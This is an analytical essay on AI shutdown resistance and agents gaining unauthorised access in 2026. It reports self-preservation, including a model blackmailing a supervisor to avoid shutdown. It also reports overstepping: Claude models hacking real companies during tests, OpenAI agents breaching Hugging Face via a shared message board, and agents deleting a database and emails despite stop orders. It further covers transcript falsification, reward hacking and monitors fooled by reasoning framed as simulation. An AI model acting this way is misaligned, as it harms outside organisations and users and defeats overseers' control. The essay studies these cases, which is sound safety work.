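Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would prevent resistance in every case. Some resistance remained when Schlatter's team tried clearer instructions, and those instructions also worked less well in the DeepMind test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that behaviour this sensitive to wording is poor evidence for a strong survival drive, though a mild one remains possible. They see the results mainly as a warning about accidents, in which an agent does harm that neither it nor its user intended.

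In the discussion below their post, a critic objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is following exactly the logic of instrumental convergence, and that the clearer instruction merely outweighed that logic. A reply from the research side distinguished a goal that a user sets for one session, to which the user can add limits, from a goal that a model carries into every session.

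The critic is right about the resistance claim, which requires only that a model have an objective, and an assigned task counts as one. But the reply is relevant to how dangerous such resistance is. If one sentence can outweigh the objective, an operator has an easy remedy, provided that somebody thinks of the sentence beforehand.

Task completion probably isn't the whole explanation either. Thorstad also describes an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to a passage from the same research, quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same goals.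 An agent that only wanted the work done would have had little reason to resist. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

Thorstad's main objection is that one harmless task cannot support a conclusion about catastrophe. Answering a few more maths problems would have harmed nobody, so the models had no moral reason to stop. A model that resisted in this test might stop at once if continuing endangered people. But a model that overrides an operator when so little is at stake may have little aversion to overriding operators in general, unless it thinks the test is a game.

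### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, April 2026) compares 23 models, the newest from the GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 generation.

Each of the 23 models advised whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on average. It answered twice from the same figures, first in the role of the system already in use and then in the role of the proposed replacement. If a model advised keeping the old system when in the first role but replacing it when in the second, its answer depended on its role. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which this happened, and it exceeded 40% for 13 of the models.

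The table sets this rate beside the score on GPQA, a difficult science test, for six of the models.

| Model | GPQA score | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 85.6% | 20.3% |
| Grok-4-fast, without reasoning | 85.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 90.3% | 61.3% |

Across all 23 models, the correlation between GPQA and self-preservation scores is about −0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample this small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4-fast, for example, score within three points of each other on GPQA but are at opposite ends of the self-preservation scale.

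More reasoning lowered the rate of resistance. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 70% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. Greater foresight would seem to predict a higher rate, but more reasoning may also have made the models better at recognising a test. When Migliarini and colleagues told one reasoning model that it was taking part in an evaluation, its rate fell from 33% to 20%. The notice did not lower the rate for the version that didn't reason.

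The test also measures advice in an assigned role, and no model had to act to stay running. Some may have argued for whichever side they were given. A low rate doesn't prove good judgment either. In a version with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with lower scores. That is bad advice, though an operator worried about models resisting shutdown would probably prefer it to a model resisting replacement by one with higher scores.

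Other results are inconclusive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires from 2023 in which larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, but the research did not compare models of different capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test and GPT-6 Astra in none, but the test measured whether models stayed within the scope of a task, not how they responded to correction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

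These tests show no clear trend in resistance as models become more capable. The tests differ in their tasks and in what they measure, and the models differ in training as well as capability.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A capable agent might resist correction once and then stop. To keep resisting for hours or days, it would have to pursue the same goal through many steps. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether models' failures are consistent in this way.

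They had each model attempt the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

Coding tasks give the simplest example, because automatic tests check the result. Suppose an agent passes one of these tests in a fraction m of its attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average error is 1 − m, the bias part is (1 − m)² and the variance is m(1 − m). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals m. It is therefore the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that the last attempt failed, and this interpretation also holds for a whole set of tests.

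Two agents can each fail 10% of the tests on a job for different reasons. One has learned something wrong and fails the same test on every attempt, so trying again never helps and its incoherence is 0. The other is unreliable and fails each test at random in a tenth of its attempts. Its incoherence is 90%, because a new attempt usually passes.

Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and real software repairs. They also used questionnaires about AI safety, including self-preservation. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which has versions of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a logarithmic measure of error, and other versions gave similar results.

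### Longer reasoning and larger models

Errors were more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning and on software repairs that took more actions. Hard questions usually need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer attempts were considerably more incoherent.

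A commenter on one critique thought this was obvious, because models make more mistakes on complex tasks. But in the coding measure, difficulty alone has the opposite effect, because a test that an agent always fails counts entirely as bias.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a better objection. Longer chains of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible, so the result may reflect the questions rather than the models. That would weaken any claim about how models work, but it would matter less for a forecast, as long as the long jobs people give agents also leave room for many plausible mistakes.

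Allowing a model more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in most cases. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced it much more, since the variance of an average of E answers is 1/E of the original. An agent at work usually can't do this, because it would have to attempt the task many times from the same starting point, and its first attempt may do something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

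The effect of model size on incoherence depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call that rise noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so incoherence rose.

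In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that most of the results on size show incoherence holding steady or falling as models get larger. In the imitation experiment, the small models missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, so their failure is weak evidence about a capable model with a wrong aim. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the relationship with size is complex, but that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. He considers the effect of task length extremely robust. The evidence supports his narrower position, but it does not settle whether the errors of the most capable models will be more or less coherent.

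### Whether inconsistency prevents sustained resistance

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would plausibly limit resistance, because an agent with a 95% chance of keeping to a plan at each step has a 36% chance of keeping to it for 20 steps and less than a 1% chance for 100. An agent that notices its mistakes and returns to the plan would do much better.

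But incoherence is the share of a model's error that doesn't come from bias, so a rise in incoherence doesn't show whether the amount of error from bias has grown or shrunk. Suppose a new model's error falls from 200 units per thousand jobs to 20, while its incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. The error from bias falls from 100 units per thousand jobs to 5. If firms gave the old model a thousand jobs and give the new one a hundred thousand, the total error from bias still rises from 100 units to 500.

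The measure also compares separate attempts, whereas sustained resistance takes place within one. Suppose an agent accepts shutdown in seven runs out of ten and skilfully evades it in the other three. If stopping is the correct outcome, its errors are 70% incoherent. That figure would be the same however determined the agent was in those three runs, and the seven compliant runs wouldn't help an operator facing one of the other three.

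Applying the same arithmetic to the study by Schlatter and colleagues gives a surprising result. Models that resisted in 88% to 95% of runs had an incoherence of only 5% to 12%, so on a task that was actually about correction, the most capable models failed very consistently. Under the strongest instruction, Grok 4's few remaining failures would be 98% incoherent. The instruction made failures both rarer and less consistent. (This treats stopping as correct even in the runs without an instruction to comply, which is debatable.)

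Most of the tasks that Hägele and colleagues used had nothing to do with correction, but their safety questionnaires did. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about its own disconnection on almost every attempt. The researchers chose that example because it was among the most variable, and the model was only answering a questionnaire, not trying to stay running.

Resistance may not need a lasting goal. In the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, the critic pointed out that a model could work out afresh in each session that shutdown would interfere with its current job. It would then behave consistently because the situations are similar, even if it carried nothing over between sessions.

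In reply to RobertM, Sohl-Dickstein reasonably argues that if a highly incoherent model pursues a goal that nobody trained into it, the goal will probably vary across copies and over time. Copies would then be less likely to work towards the same unwanted end. He makes an exception for models whose training rewarded the wrong goal. The damage claim still applies to an inconsistent agent, as it does to a faulty relay.

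### Willingness, ability and consistency

The most direct evidence concerns models' willingness to resist. Some models continue past a correction to finish a task, at least when their instructions leave room for it. But differences in training and wording have had larger effects than any measured difference in capability, so the evidence that models have a reason to resist is much stronger than the evidence that resistance grows with capability.

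The tests show less about ability. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues, the shutdown was so easy to get past that the best models managed it nearly every time, so the study can't show how the chance of success would grow as models improve against safeguards built to withstand a capable agent. Models seem to become less consistent on longer tasks, and making them larger does not reliably fix this, but researchers have measured consistency mostly on questions with a known right answer.

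A cleaner test would give the same clear order to stop to models of several sizes with the same training, and vary how hard the order was to evade. If the larger models resisted only where evasion was easy enough for the smaller ones too, their added ability would not explain the resistance. If the larger models kept resisting when evasion got harder and the smaller ones stopped, that would be direct evidence for the capability claim.

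## How capable agents gained authority they were not given

In the shutdown tests, researchers decided in advance what each model could reach. During 2026, however, agents at several companies got into real systems that nobody meant them to access, mostly during tests of their hacking skill. The published accounts show how an agent's authority can grow while it works.

### When the bound depends on capability

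The bound H(U, T) treats the possible actions U and the time to correction T as fixed, but an agent that can read files, write programs and open accounts may be able to change both. If q stands for its capability, the bound becomes

H(U(q), T(q))

Here U(q) contains the actions that people delegated to the agent, plus any others that an agent of capability q could add before correction.

An engineer could instead put every conceivable action into U from the start, including the use of every password the agent might guess. The original proof would then hold unchanged, but for an agent on the internet, H would be the worst harm anyone could do online. U(q) gives a more useful bound, although someone has to estimate what the agent could find.

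Access tends to lead to more access. Suppose that each system an agent enters contains five leads to other systems, such as saved passwords, and that the agent can use each lead with probability p. Each system then gives access to 5p others on average. The formula for spreading damage applies here with g = 5p, so the agent enters an average of 1 / (1 − 5p) systems, counting the first. That is two systems if p is 10%, four if it is 15%, and 20 if it is 19%. If p is 20% or more, the number can grow until the agent runs out of leads or time. A modest improvement in skill can therefore greatly increase the agent's authority. Deleting saved passwords limits this growth by reducing the number of leads. With only two leads per system, even an agent that can use 40% of them reaches five systems on average.

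Capability can affect T in two ways. A faster agent does more before anyone responds. If the response takes half an hour, an agent that works ten times as fast can do what would take a slower one five hours. A capable agent's activity may also look harmless to whoever is monitoring it, which delays the response.

None of this requires a wish for power. In the finite-task model, finishing the job is worth 100 to the agent. Suppose it would finish with probability m using the access it has, and with probability m′ if it had more. Ignoring delay, the extra access is worth

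100 × (m′ − m)

and the agent has a reason to take it if this exceeds the effort plus its aversion to doing so. If the agent is already 95% likely to finish and a found password would make that 97%, the password is worth only 2. If the job is impossible without the password and 30% likely with it, the password is worth 30. The agent needs no plans for the password after the job. Its incentive is strongest when people have set it a job that it can't do with the tools they supplied, which happened repeatedly in 2026.

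### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers seven test runs by four Claude models. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise set in a fictional scenario, in which the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were in bounds. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. Each run used a single copy of a model and took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

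In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by creating a conflict between two network addresses. It recognised that the exercise was now impossible and entered the command to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for the flag and got into a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation, where it found a password that gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

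An unreleased research model also lost its target when the test environment automatically shut it down after 24 hours. The model searched for it online and scanned roughly 9,000 targets, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first account of the incidents. The model mistook some real computers for other contestants' machines. It tried to enter several and got into one company's system, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It stopped when it recognised the company's name and decided the company was out of bounds.

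In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. Then it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It downloaded user records, collected chat histories and deleted an account, and stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. It attacked the same company in three other runs.

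Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. It spent most of the run trying to get an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. It then published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the run timed out while the model was preparing another.

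Anthropic describes no case in which a person stopped a run. One model stopped itself, and the others ran out of time, tokens or access. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and found the January case only in August. The two affected organisations it reached in July had not noticed anything.

The research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, the chance that it would still be going would be 57% after 100 actions and 6% after 500. But if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

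A working way to end the task would probably have prevented that attack. In another replay, the instructions allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, and it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This model and Opus 4.6 both broke into outside systems even though they were willing to quit, so an agent can acquire authority without resisting correction.

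### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic diagnosed two faults in the models: recklessness, and biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively in a way that justifies carrying on.

The best evidence of bias comes from showing copies of a model the same outputs out of context. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. The research model recognised 31%, compared with 66% for its separate copies, though this comparison covers only the period when the model was investigating the question.

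An agent that reasons this way can act despite a strong aversion to causing harm. In the threshold model, the aversion should count only in proportion to how likely the agent thinks harm is. An aversion worth 100 shrinks to 5 if the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its target is real. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway.

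Other replays suggest that the stated probability had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, so that the internet looked more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

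Opus 4.7 was reckless in a different way. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the site was reachable. The model said it had authorisation 75% of the time when asked, but when asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It left the company alone when Anthropic added a firm note from the operator forbidding access.

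However, instructions can lose their effect as a run goes on. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since. The model's original run contained nearly 1,900 actions, and a sealed network connection would keep working throughout a run of that length.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercises, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal what the models had done, as one would expect if the agents were using access only for the task. But the findings rest partly on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, and Mythos 5's account sometimes varied with the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

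Biased reasoning can also lengthen T, even when the model doesn't intend to conceal anything. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which is based on a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning presented everything as simulated. The system flagged about 50% of the actions when that reasoning was removed.

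### Anthropic's change of mind and METR's investigation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make models behave as intended), mainly because it thought the models had believed their targets were simulated. By 31 August, it blamed both operations and alignment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September it withdrew its July claim about what the models believed, conceding that it should not have relied solely on their own statements. Anthropic had also treated the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign in July, but replays later showed that the model rarely made that decision.

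The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million and found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The first term was eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its conclusions yet, so for now the only diagnosis of the four incidents is Anthropic's. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate from this investigation and is based only on the company's August risk report.

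### Hundreds of agents against Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search was much larger. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a flag. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet.

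OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and here too, some of those tasks may have been impossible. Agents that were stuck found unknown flaws in the package service, used them to reach the internet, and left messages for one another in the service's folder names. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. Together the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

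The message board greatly enlarged U. If a thousand agents each find one password and share them, each agent has a thousand passwords instead of one. One agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed on the internet, and another used them to get much further. Agents also recruited each other, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods. The earlier estimate for identical copies, N × H, would be far too low for such a group if H were that of an isolated agent.

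Some agents accepted permission from other agents that had no authority to give it. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. By 19 July, the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

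OpenAI first described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the right flags and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. It gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version made no such check.

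Unlike the Claude models, some agents also tampered with the record. They looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to get a better score, but a false transcript can also mislead a human investigator.

According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, so correction there took about two days. Counting from the first recovered action on 9 July, the agents took 17,613 actions, an average of roughly three a minute. A person taking one action a minute for eight hours a day would need about 37 days to take that many.

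Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse the attackers' log, which took hours instead of days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran an open model on its own machines.

OpenAI took longer to respond. Its security alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access. One of its teams had seen the message board and unauthorised internet use in late May. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

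### Google, Meta and a car rental database

Google and Meta had similar cases. *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. In August, Meta disclosed that a misconfigured test had let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company.

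The security firm Irregular ran the tests in both cases, as well as those in which Anthropic found its first three incidents. According to Irregular, the Meta case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta are therefore partly repeats of one fault. They show that models from different companies will use such an opening, but they are weaker evidence of how often openings occur than unrelated incidents would be.

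An ordinary coding job can go wrong in much the same way. In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding tool running on Claude Opus 4.6. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the agent deleted the company's entire database in nine seconds, despite a rule against destructive actions without explicit permission. The outage lasted 30 hours, and the company recovered its data two days later.

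The agent wrote afterwards that it had been trying to fix a credential mismatch. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused an action, as Anthropic found with its own models. But the agent clearly had access that could destroy the database, which is far more authority than a routine task needs. The failure took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to supervise. Narrower access would have made U smaller, and a backup that the agent couldn't touch and the company could restore quickly would have reduced the harm.

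### Failures of containment

Ortutay notes that industry critics attribute many of these events to security lapses by the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly stresses that the Anthropic incidents were not caused by a model deciding to break out. Anthropic largely agrees, and believes the four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

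The bound is consistent with both this reading and Anthropic's diagnosis of the models. Isolation keeps U small, so H stays low whatever the model is inclined to do. If the isolation has a gap, the model's skill and inclinations determine how much it exploits the gap. Suppose one test environment in 100 has a gap, and a model would exploit a gap in one run out of ten. Harm then occurs in one run out of 1,000. Closing half the gaps would halve that rate, and so would training the model to exploit them half as often.

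The containment reading is strongest for Anthropic's tests, where the connection was open and, according to the July account, the models used only basic techniques. It is weaker for OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox before the agents found previously unknown flaws. In that case, whether there was a usable gap depended on the agents' capability, so authority and capability were no longer independent factors in the calculation. A critic could reply that a sealed test should not have included a shared service with internet access. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test environments.

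Isolation is not always possible, though. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions online during that test too. PocketOS's agent would have been of little use without some access to the company's systems. When a job requires access, safety depends on how narrow that access is and how the agent behaves within it.

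### New routes, mostly for the same task

The agents at OpenAI got around a repair, whereas MCAS could not bypass the cutout switches. After heavy agent activity brought down the package service on 4 July, the company's engineers removed exposed credentials, blocked one known way of gaining extra privileges and rebuilt the service. On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through another weakness and set up a new message board.

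The agents in the July tests were probably new runs with no memory of the repair, so they may not have been resisting correction. They had very hard tasks and enough skill to search for a way through. Either way, closing the route that one agent used doesn't restore the old bound if the next agent can find another.

The difference from power-seekers is less sharp. The Claude models behaved much like agents with a finite task, since they took access in order to find a flag, and two of them were willing to abandon the search. Many of the agents at OpenAI also behaved this way, even when they had come to see their task as satisfying the scorer.

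OpenAI reports that some other agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. A lone agent with a finite task has no reason to keep a password it has finished with, but among hundreds of agents with different tasks, another may still have a use for it. This behavior comes close to power-seeking, even if the group's purpose was still to pass a test. Some agents instead called the attack unethical and left, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

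## How often agents exceed their instructions, and whether capability changes that

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI became public because they were serious, so they are a poor guide to how often agents overstep. Many cases are more ordinary. In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so.

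Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account of what happened next. The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation, a step called compaction, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent it four messages, starting with a question about what it was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

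The agent could delete emails the whole time, and the only limit was Yue's instruction, which existed only as text in the conversation. It's unclear from the messages which kind of persistence this was, because the model may never have processed the orders to stop, or may have read them and continued. Either way, a read-only email connection would still have prevented deletion after compaction, and it would have been enough for making suggestions.

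### A benchmark built from real cases

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases like this from news reports, forums, legal documents and research. They turned each one into a test task that specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the job, and the actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the user asks an agent to work out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. Posting a reply from the user's account counts as overstepping, even if the agent also finds the right fix. They made another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure, and called the full set of 286 AuthorizationBench.

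Every task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. The instruction may be vague, or a forbidden shortcut may take fewer steps than the permitted route. In one type of task, an early detail about the limits can get lost in the volume of material, much as in Yue's inbox. Only two of the 14 types of pressure are malicious, such as a planted message containing orders for the agent. The test software leaves both the permitted and the forbidden routes open, so only the agent's judgment keeps it within bounds. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but never volunteers information.

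The researchers ran each of 286 tasks with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), at low and high reasoning effort, and in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. This produced 6,864 runs. A separate model judged the results. A person checked 100 of the runs and agreed with the model's verdict on overstepping in 97.

Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. In matched tasks, they did so more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), so protection against attackers would leave many of these cases unprevented.

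Zhang and colleagues go too far in writing that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. The tasks grew out of known failures, and all of them contain pressure that many everyday jobs lack. But the benchmark could also have missed violations, because the judge looked only for the forbidden actions listed for each task. Runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, too short to detect failures that take days to develop.

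Comparing low and high reasoning effort helps show whether capability affects how often agents overstep, because the model and its training stay the same. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The rates for individual combinations changed by up to about six percentage points in either direction, but none of these changes was statistically reliable.

However, effort is only one part of capability, and more of it did not always help. At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash often kept exploring until it ran out of turns. In one run it was supposed to find a sales target in its workspace, but it searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. The other three models finished about 95% of the tasks, so extra reasoning had little room to make them more capable. The result is evidence against a large effect of reasoning on short, fairly easy jobs, but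 it is weak evidence about long or very hard ones.

### Whether asking the user helps

In about a third of the runs, the agent consulted the simulated user before finishing. It overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. Asking may have reduced overstepping, but the researchers did not choose at random which agents would ask, so something else may have made an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep.

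Suppose half the tasks have an obvious boundary and half have a subtle one. Agents overstep in 10% of the obvious tasks and 30% of the subtle ones, whether or not they ask a question. But they notice the obvious boundaries more often, so they ask in 50% of the obvious tasks and 12% of the subtle ones. Agents would then overstep in about 14% of the runs where they asked and about 23% of the runs where they didn't. These rates are close to the real ones, even though asking has no effect in this example.

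The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area, but these adjustments would not remove a difference between obvious and subtle boundaries. An experiment that required a random half of the agents to ask could settle the question.

The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It replied whenever an agent asked, and it was instructed to refuse every forbidden proposal. A real user may be unavailable, or may approve the proposal. Even if asking caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would only reduce the overall rate from 19.2% to 14.0%, about a quarter.

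### Newer models and simulated incidents

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. It rebuilt parts of its incidents as simulations and tested eight of its models. In one scenario, a hacking exercise had no solution within its stated scope. Severely harmful actions included faking an identity, planting malicious software and breaking into an outside system. In the other, the model could not finish a coding job without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in. The table lists the models roughly from older to newer.

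| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (hacking exercise) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (coding job) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the eight, and it did much better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, so a more capable model can overstep less. But the improvement in the hacking exercise looks large partly because Mythos 5 did so badly. The older, less capable Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5.1. The improvement is clearer in the sandbox results.

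Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact figures or the order of the models. An automated auditor ran each simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. In the hacking exercise, every model that did something severely harmful had first correctly stated that the situation was fake in some way. A model might be more careful with real targets, although the original incidents are a reason to doubt that.

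A third scenario imitated the attack on Hugging Face, with exploits made easy so that it measured willingness rather than skill. None of the eight models attacked. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score. This version attacked in 38% of runs, and the ordinary Opus 4.8 in none. The two versions are presumably about equally skilled, so this is good evidence that training can greatly change how often a model oversteps.

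### Rates from system cards and outside testing

Developers publish a report called a system card when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 notes that the model sometimes took risky actions without first asking the user. Four months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reported that the newer model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the newer model's internal workings suggested that it recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them.

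Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports widely varying rates. When Anthropic monitored its own use of the model, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, which it thinks is probably less often than Mythos 5 did. In a test where the model reached a login screen and had no password, it tried to guess one every time, as did all the other Claude models tested. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious to get past the screen.

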